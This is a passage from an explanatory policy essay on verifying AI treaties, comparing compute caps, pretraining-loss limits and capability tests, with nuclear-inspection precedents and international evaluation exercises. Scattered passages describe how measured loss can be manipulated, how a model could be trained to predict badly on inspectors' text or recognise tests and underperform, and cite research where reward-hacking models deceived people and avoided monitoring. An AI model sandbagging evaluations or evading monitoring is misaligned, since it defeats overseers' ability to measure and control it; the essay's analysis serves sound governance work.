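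The reply is correct about what declared chips are doing, but physical evidence still limits how much computation an owner can hide. Without trusting the owner, an inspector can count the chips and calculate the most computation they could have done. In 30 days, 1,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed can do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to break a cap of 10^24 but not one of 10^25. When a model fails a capability test, inspectors get no comparable upper limit on what it can do.

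## Using pretraining loss as the limit

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Limiting it is a middle option between limiting compute and limiting capability. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when developers use more chips, and setting a loss limit does not require anyone to decide in advance which tasks are dangerous.

### Predicting the next word

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation of loss, the average of −ln p, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models start from the word "I" and each gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next:

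| Next word | Model A's probability | −ln p | Model B's probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 10% | 2.30 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 5% | 3.00 |
| Average | | 2.30 | | 1.94 |

Researchers also call the loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 10 for model A and about 7 for model B. A perplexity of 10 means that model A's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

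Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit does not loosen as algorithms improve. If a new training method halves the compute needed to reach the limit, developers have to stop after using half as much compute.

The test is also cheap. Running a million tokens of text through a model with 400 billion active parameters takes

2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 8 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about half an hour's work for one H100 at 40% utilisation. No biologist has to grade the answers. Inspectors could test every checkpoint during training, and developers can forecast the final loss from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A loss limit could therefore apply before a dangerous model exists, which was MIRI's main reason for choosing compute.

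However, a loss limit gets easier to break in secret as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a forbidden loss that 10,000 H100s can reach in a year today would take only about 1,100 H100s running for a year two years later. Satellites could not reliably find a site that small.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, a program that stores text in as little space as possible. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program that can predict which words are likely can give them short codes. Pachocki argues that better compressors drive much of the progress in AI, so developers should compare their loss figures and use them in shared safety standards.

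As Kaplan summarises the proposal, AI companies would all accept the same limits, defined by loss and other measures. Each company would promise to stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. This is a voluntary arrangement between companies, not a draft treaty. OpenAI's essay on limiting superintelligence followed eight days later.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which its models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The middle column converts each figure into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss).

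| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | OpenAI's current models |
| 0.76 | 47% | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects |

These losses are much lower than those in the chocolate example because code is repetitive and many of its symbols can be predicted almost with certainty. Small differences in loss accumulate over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.70 gives a typical 100-token passage about 400 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it (e^6 ≈ 400).

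The measure in Pachocki's post does not capture what chain-of-thought reasoning adds, because such reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not reduce the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI also admits its test sample is small. Another drawback is that publishing the results shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

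A more serious problem for a drafter is that nobody knows what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki forecasts that something important will happen between 0.68 and 0.70, but the forecast does not list the capabilities models will have there. A government that agreed to a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know which dangers it had avoided.

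### How fast the limit would arrive

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as it did before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of 12 of the 13 models OpenAI reported, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

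The change of rate makes a large difference to anyone negotiating a limit. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 takes

0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7 years

at the old rate, but only

0.06 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.38 years, or 4.6 months,

at the new one. The authors of MIRI's draft expected one or two years to pass before their treaty took effect. At the new rate, developers would have passed a limit of 0.70 long before then.

The new rate is based on less than a year of data from one company. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates a fourfold to tenfold speed-up, depending on how it fits the trend. At four to ten times the old rate of 0.022, reaching 0.70 would take three to eight months.

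In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues for a less alarming explanation, which is that improvements OpenAI should have made gradually all arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could also use chips it had accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat.

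If gw is right, both of METR's rates are misleading, because the first covers the period of delay and the second the period of catching up. The average over the whole period would be a better guide. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in roughly four years, an average of about 0.058 a year.

| Assumed fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
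| 0.058 (average since GPT-3.5) | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6 months |

Anthropic's figures give gw's explanation some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This suggests much of the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve is particular to OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster too.

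The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may result from how OpenAI measured its models. OpenAI tests them on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones, so their scores could improve more on code than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, which makes Ord's explanation less likely, though Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models.

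None of these straight lines can continue indefinitely, because loss has a floor and each further improvement usually takes more compute than the last. But Pachocki thinks AI could bring many fundamental advances in pretraining, in quick succession, as soon as 2027. Drafters should plan for loss to fall from the level of today's best models to 0.70 in a year or less, because the slower estimate assumes a rate of improvement that OpenAI has already exceeded.

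### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. The main danger Kaplan wants them to help avoid is AI developing its successors (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica adds that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

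Kaplan nevertheless objects to using loss alone as a limit because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can manipulate it, and such a limit would give them a reason to do more reinforcement learning.

The evidence on missed gains comes from comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

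| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A developer can also change its measured loss without changing what the model can do. Kaplan mentions altering the training recipe or the format of the test. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

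More subtly, a developer could multiply every probability the model assigns by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to meaningless symbols. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would score about 0.81. This would hide more progress than a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.68. The model would still rank real words in the same order, and the developer could remove the meaningless symbols before using it.

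Inspectors with access to the parameters would easily find and reverse that change. They could also train the model briefly on similar text and use the lowest loss they obtain, as they might use the highest verified score in a capability test. But a state could make a change that is harder to undo, such as training the model to predict badly whenever the text looks like the inspectors' sample, so loss tests are open to sandbagging too.

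The last objection is that developers who cannot lower the loss will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high scores even if it gets them in ways its developers did not intend. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and avoid monitoring. A loss limit could therefore lead to models that are more capable than their loss suggests and also less trustworthy.

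Lorica reports a related worry that companies could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train models, then make a large jump as soon as the parties raised the limit. Small experiments would be legal under a loss limit, as they are under a compute cap.

Kaplan proposes tracking several things at once:

- models' overall capability
- their ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

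Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies and keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. This approach covers the dangers better than loss does, but it would be much harder to write into a treaty. The proposal sets no limit on any of the three quantities. Anthropic and METR could not reach a firm answer this autumn on one of them, the speed-up of research, even though they were cooperating. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial and that there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

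### How much progress a loss limit would miss

Loss and capability scores have diverged in both directions. In the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss changed little, but capability progress sped up. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's composite score nor METR's shows a matching change.

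In a December 5 research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time. But a model working on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens, find a mistake and try another approach. Getting better at this can raise test scores even if the loss barely changes.

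The balance between these two abilities has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Capability scores could therefore rise steadily while the source of the improvement shifted from better use of long reasoning to better prediction. The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. The composite scores may also be missing something, since the models that reached about 0.76 began to produce mathematics that earlier ones could not.

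Because of this divergence, a treaty's loss limit could have no effect during the years of fastest progress, then suddenly become binding when capability was rising no faster than before.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models of each period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

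If the same is true of the leading companies, a loss limit would at most halve the pace of progress. The developers in the study were free to work on pretraining. Under a limit, they would move those researchers and chips to post-training, which might speed up the other half of progress. But that half might also slow down, because developers of downloadable models often learn from the outputs of stronger models and would have less to learn if the strongest models stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies.

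Halving the pace would still be very useful to governments that want more time to prepare. It would not satisfy those who want a ban on superintelligence, because it would only double the time it takes to reach superintelligence.

### The test text

To use loss in a treaty, the parties must agree on which text the models must predict. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves. Neither company is likely to give its private code to a competitor, and the American government would not want either company to give it to China.

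The text used to measure loss has to stay secret, as test questions do under a capability limit. A developer who knows the text could train its model to predict it badly, or remove similar material from the training data. In an ordinary test, examiners worry that a developer will train its model on the questions, but under a loss limit this would hurt the developer because it would lower the model's loss.

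A neutral body could commission new text for each round of testing. Ivanov did something similar by using only material that appeared after all the models had finished collecting training data. The body would need a large sample to measure small differences. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2, finding the average to within 0.005 with 95% confidence takes

(1.96 × 2 ÷ 0.005)^2 ≈ 600,000 tokens.

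In practice the sample would need more tokens, because tokens from the same document are not independent. Each new sample must also be as hard to predict as the last, or a model could become illegal only because its sample was easier. For example, text that an AI model helped to write would probably be easier for related models to predict. The body could use older models to correct for differences in difficulty, as it would when replacing the tasks in a capability test.

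### Comparing companies and languages

Models divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. A treaty that banned models with a loss per token below 0.90 would ban the first model and allow the second.

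Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this, giving 0.20 for both models. Taylor and McCoy describe another way to correct for differences in tokenization in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, and Ivanov also corrected for them. These differences could affect even OpenAI's own curve, because GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

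Differences between languages are harder to correct. A Chinese model trained mostly on Chinese text would probably predict English less well than an American model of equal ability. If the treaty used only English, the Chinese developer could build a stronger model before reaching the limit. Measuring loss per character doesn't help, because a Chinese character carries much more information than an English letter. The parties could set separate limits for English, Chinese and code, and prohibit a model that crosses any of them. They would have to negotiate each limit, and neither government would have an obvious way to show that a limit in one language was as strict as a limit in the other.

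Average loss also depends mostly on the words and symbols that occur most often. Two models could have the same loss even if one knows far more about a rare subject such as virology. A biology model that predicts DNA sequences might have no meaningful score on English or code. A loss limit is therefore a poor choice for governments that mainly fear engineered pandemics, and a better one for those that worry about general ability.

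### Confirming which model inspectors measured

Inspectors would also have to test a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, which most leading companies never release. Post-training changes the probabilities that a model gives to ordinary text, so the public version may not show how well the base model predicted it. A party could cheat by submitting a weaker base model and claiming that the public version came from it.

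To rule this out, inspectors could re-run samples of the later training and confirm that it leads from the tested checkpoint to the finished model. They would re-run samples in the same way to check a declared run under a compute limit, and both checks require the same access to chips and records.

The treaty would also have to define where pretraining ends. If it required only one test, a developer could stop just above the limit, submit the model, and then keep training it on ordinary text and call that post-training. A safer rule would apply the limit to every checkpoint, including those from later training, and let inspectors choose which ones to test. It should also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, since OpenAI's published data already include such a model.

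The nearest existing arrangement is voluntary. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them the kind of access its internal risk teams have. Evaluators with that access could probably confirm a loss figure.

A loss figure reveals less than the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss figures. Rival governments might therefore agree to exchange them. But to trust the figures, each government would need its inspectors to examine the other's base models and training records, which are among developers' most closely guarded secrets.

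## The expertise each kind of limit can draw on

Either kind of limit needs checks that both sides believe. People who already count and track sensitive goods for governments can help check a compute limit, while checking a capability limit depends on AI testers, whose profession is much younger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since the early 1960s, whereas Britain set up the first government institute for testing AI in November 2023.

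| Limit | Who could check it | What they can do now | What they have never done, on the public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Nuclear material accountants | Compare an owner's records with measured stocks; seal stores and watch them by camera | Count computing operations |
| Compute | Export-control officers | License chip sales, investigate buyers, visit some of them after delivery | Follow every chip until someone scraps it |
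| Compute | Chip and data-centre engineers | Log what each chip is doing; plan power and cooling | Prove to a hostile inspector that their logs are true |
| Compute | Imagery analysts | Find large data centres from their cooling equipment | Rule out small or disguised sites |
| Capability | AI safety institutes | Test models, sometimes before release, if the developer agrees | Test a rival state's secret model |
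| Capability | Independent evaluators | Design tests and review companies' risk reports | Compel a developer to give them access |
| Capability | Company test teams | Test a model throughout its training | Report a result that would make their own model illegal |
| Capability | National weapons laboratories | Judge whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon | Share those tests with a rival |

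### Counting plutonium

The closest thing to a compute inspectorate is the IAEA's safeguards system, which keeps states from diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. At an ordinary nuclear power station, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, compare their serial numbers with the operator's records, seal them in place and leave a camera running. The same routine would also work for AI chips.

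Some plants dissolve used fuel to extract its plutonium, and there inspectors have to measure liquids and powders instead. They calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The answer is almost never exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error is 1%, the accounts have a margin of error of 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so 80 kg is enough for about ten.

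Counting a large cluster's operations has the same weakness, because the small share that inspectors can't account for may be enough to exceed a low cap. Nuclear inspectors deal with this by using seals, cameras and surprise visits as well as accounting, and compute inspectors would have to do the same.

Good accounts of declared material also don't help inspectors find undeclared material. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and reported no diversion, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Hidden chips would pose the same problem, so an AI treaty should give inspectors this wider access from the start.

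Nuclear safeguards are a weak precedent for inspecting the states that an AI treaty would most need to cover. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, offer only civilian sites they choose. The IAEA therefore has long experience of inspecting states that have renounced nuclear weapons, but very little of inspecting the military stocks of states that have them.

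Finke suggests that states accepted such intrusive checks because many of them thought nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at a third or more. If Finke is right, accountants can supply the method for checking compliance with an AI treaty, but governments will let them in only once they are about as frightened of AI as they were of nuclear war.

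### Rating computers for export

Export-control officers have the most direct experience of writing a computing limit into law. In the 1990s the United States rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated the rating from a machine's design without having to test it, much as a treaty might use a chip's peak FLOP/s.

In early 1996 a seller needed a licence to send a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. By 2002 the threshold for that group had risen 95-fold to 190,000 MTOPS, doubling about every 11 months. Ordinary products kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop Macintosh as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon.

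Officials raised the threshold because there is little point in requiring a license for computers that anyone can buy in a shop. Each increase therefore depended more on what was on the market than on what a military buyer could do with the newly permitted machines. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because the rating covered one machine at a time and a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful one. The government replaced the measure in 2006.

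A performance number is easy to administer and revise, but commercial pressure pushes it upwards. A cap on training compute would have to come down as algorithms improve. Officials have some experience of tightening limits. In October 2023, the United States made its controls on AI chips stricter after Nvidia had designed the H800, the chip DeepSeek used, to comply with the 2022 limits. But those controls restricted a rival's purchases, whereas a treaty would require each government to tighten the limit on its own companies.

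The engineers who run data centres know more about what chips are doing than accountants or licensing officers do, but they work for the organisations under inspection. An inspectorate would have to hire some of them away, at the salaries AI companies pay. Cloud companies have some practice acting on a government's behalf. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that they already have to provide information to help prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material. Governments already employ imagery analysts. American and Soviet analysts counted each other's missile silos from orbit in the 1970s, under agreements that forbade either side to interfere with the other's satellites.

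### Who can test for dangerous abilities

Government institutes have grown quickly. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the following four years. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, equal to two years of funding at the later rate. The Prime Minister's Office has since offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

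Funding doesn't give the institute a right to examine a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the report is accurate, a government's testers could not count on access to a model even from an allied country, and a treaty would have to provide access to a rival's models.

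The American institute, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also assesses adversaries' models. In 2026 it tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and did not need permission because their developers had published the parameters.

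CAISSI is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its staff may be excellent testers, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral judge of whether an American model is legal. The centre's future is also insecure. In June a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

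Independent evaluators such as METR have built many of the most useful tests, but they can examine only what developers let them see. A company's own team can examine a model at every stage, but its employer would lose the most if the team honestly reported a bad result. Inspectors would still need that team, because nobody else knows how to get an unfamiliar model to perform at its best. The inspectors should choose the tests themselves, however, and watch them run.

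For some weapons, only government laboratories can judge whether an AI model's answers are correct. A university biologist can often tell whether advice on growing a virus is sound, but few people outside a weapons laboratory can do the same for advice on a nuclear device, and they mostly can't explain how they know. Since 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, has tested Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a classified setting. It later helped Anthropic build a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. One developer has therefore already drawn on this expertise, but it is an American company and received the help under American secrecy rules.

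### What joint testing has found

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, already test models together. They founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

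The new name reflects a narrower purpose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's task as building recognised ways to measure advanced AI, with Britain coordinating in 2026. The network is a scientific group with no power to inspect anyone or rule on a model.

Its pilot exercise is the best evidence on whether different countries get the same result. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the same downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores on a set of school arithmetic problems and a set of reading questions, some of which had no answer:

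| Team | Arithmetic, % correct | Reading score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

At first, the arithmetic scores differed by more than five points, even though all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two implementation details: the length they allowed for an answer and the way their software picked out the final number. After they fixed these, the scores were nearly the same.

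The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team asked it to reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got a score more than nine points higher than the British team's. No team had made a mistake, but if a treaty had banned models that score above 80 on that test, the American team would have reported a violation and the other two would have cleared the same model.

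Competent teams could reconcile their results within weeks, which is encouraging for a treaty, but these teams were allies who met weekly and shared their code. They also had a model that anyone could download and questions with known answers. Rivals who exchanged only final scores would have been left guessing why their results differed.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise, which was presented in Paris in February 2025. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant, and the United States did not join the following exercise either.

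That third exercise, the largest so far, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two halves. In one, Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would help with fraud or leak private information. People and two other AI models then marked each attempt as safe or unsafe. Depending on the language, the better AI marker's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other's in 23% to 41%. The AI markers were usually more lenient. People also disagreed among themselves, for example over whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor.

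In the cybersecurity half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles, ten times each. After a common baseline run, each institute changed different settings, so the exercise mainly showed which settings matter. Most had little effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no additional puzzles being solved. Making the output more random clearly hurt one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues identify the affected model as the first in their results but as the second in their summary of best practices, a small error that a lawyer would find in a treaty dispute.

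More importantly, some of the tests were faulty. The instructions for one puzzle gave the wrong name for a file the model had to open, and that mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. Searches of the records found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of these puzzles were still solvable, but Seah and colleagues warn that the scores may understate what the models could do. A model that exceeds a capability limit would be cleared if a faulty test hid its ability.

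Most members have contributed to these exercises without controlling them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the role of every institute and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and marked the answers, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. This doesn't show that Kenya couldn't run one, but it suggests that under a treaty with many parties, most would have to trust the results a few institutes reported.

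In July 2026 the network finished its first agreed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers existing tests that a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It omits tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessments that need specialist knowledge, trials of whether a model helps people do something, and advice on writing new tests and interpreting results. A treaty against models that help novices make pathogens would need nearly everything it omits. The gap may narrow, since the network plans to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But ten friendly governments took almost two years to agree on the easiest part.

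### Measuring a bomb from another continent

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is the best precedent for limiting an output that inspectors can't observe directly. Each side had to infer the size of the other's explosions from earthquake detectors thousands of kilometres away.

Seismologists convert the magnitude m of the tremor into an explosive yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size. Typical formulas for the two main test sites are

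Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y.

The formulas for estimating an explosion's yield from its seismic magnitude differ between Nevada and Kazakhstan because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath Kazakhstan. A legal Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of about 6.1. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula gives roughly 470 kilotons, which would look like a flagrant violation.

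American officials knew about the difference and corrected for it, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. They could not settle the matter because the Americans knew the yields of many explosions in Nevada but almost none in Kazakhstan. The treaty's protocol provided for the two sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification, and the US Senate had not ratified the treaty. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were likely violations. Moscow denied it, and much of the scientific evidence supported the denial.

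The two governments broke the deadlock with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. On August 17 Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 American scientists helped measure a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. They used seismometers and also ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without assumptions about the rock between continents. Each side could then check its seismic formula against an explosion whose yield both accepted. A new protocol followed in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

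The lesson for a capability limit is to calibrate the tests before anyone makes an accusation. The same test score may mean different things for an American and a Chinese model, just as the same magnitude did at the two test sites. In an equivalent experiment, each side would bring a model whose abilities it had deliberately set, say one trained with virology papers and one without, and both teams would test both models. Neither model would need to be secret or dangerous. If the teams could not tell which model was which, they would find out before they had to rely on the tests in a real dispute.

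The parties in 1974 also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers can't predict a test's yield exactly. A capability threshold would need a similar allowance.

The comparison understates how easily AI test results can be kept artificially low. A model may recognise a test and underperform, or its developer can make it underperform, and this can happen at any level of ability. A bomb can't adjust its yield in response to being measured. A state can muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but a cavity big enough for 150 kilotons would be impractical to dig. Capability testing also has no equivalent yet of the crushed cable, a second kind of measurement that gives the true value when the first is in doubt.

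### What each side would have to reveal

The number and locations of a country's chips are awkward to disclose, but satellite images and company announcements already reveal much of this for the largest sites. Records of what the chips are doing are far more sensitive, because a competitor could learn from them that a big training run has begun, which customers are renting capacity, or how much of a cloud company's work is for an army. Records of military workloads are the most sensitive, because a government may refuse to confirm that the workloads exist.

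Capability tests expose two other kinds of secret, the first of which is knowledge of weapons. A good set of questions about a pathogen or a warhead reveals which steps its writers consider difficult, and the marking scheme contains the answers. *International evaluation best practice* reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about testing methods but would withhold test material on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons, so they could not show test questions about warheads to most of the world's governments.

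The other secret is how to attack the model or use it in an attack. The record of a successful test may contain the prompt that got past a company's filters or a working method of breaking into widely used software, either of which would be useful to an inspector who took it home.

These secrets also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A schedule of training runs is of little use to a rival once the resulting model is on sale, but a method for making a pathogen more lethal will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today, and no treaty can make it secret again once it has been disclosed. For this reason alone, rivals should be more willing to open their chip records than their weapons tests.

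Governments have looked for ways to confirm a fact without revealing the details behind it. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. A computer took the secret measurements and showed the inspectors only a red or a green light. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but no treaty used it, partly because each side had to trust the computer. Running a secret test on a secret model in a neutral data centre would apply the same idea to AI, and each side would again have to trust the computer.

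The United States and China would probably find it easiest to exchange test results on models that anyone can download, since NIST already publishes assessments of Chinese ones and neither side would reveal anything new. They could next share the numbers and locations of their civilian chips. They could also plausibly run joint laboratory trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks. They would share records of military computing much later, along with tests of cyberattack ability, which each government may hope to use itself. The laboratories that write test questions about nuclear weapons might never share them.

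Allies would choose a different order. The network's members have already shared code, tasks and transcripts, which is more than rivals are likely to offer. They have published no joint inspection of anyone's chips, and have had no reason to attempt one because none of them suspects the others of hiding a data centre.

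## Writing an agreement that uses both kinds of limit

Rival governments would probably be more willing to show each other their chip records than their weapons tests, but they can't tell from chip records alone whether a model is dangerous. Most recent proposals therefore combine compute limits with capability limits. They differ on which limit determines whether a model is legal, and on what the developer may do while officials are still arguing about the model's status.

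### Compute as a filter

An agreement can use a compute threshold to select which models officials examine, then use the results of the examination to determine what the developer may do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute this way, and the EU AI Act already does.

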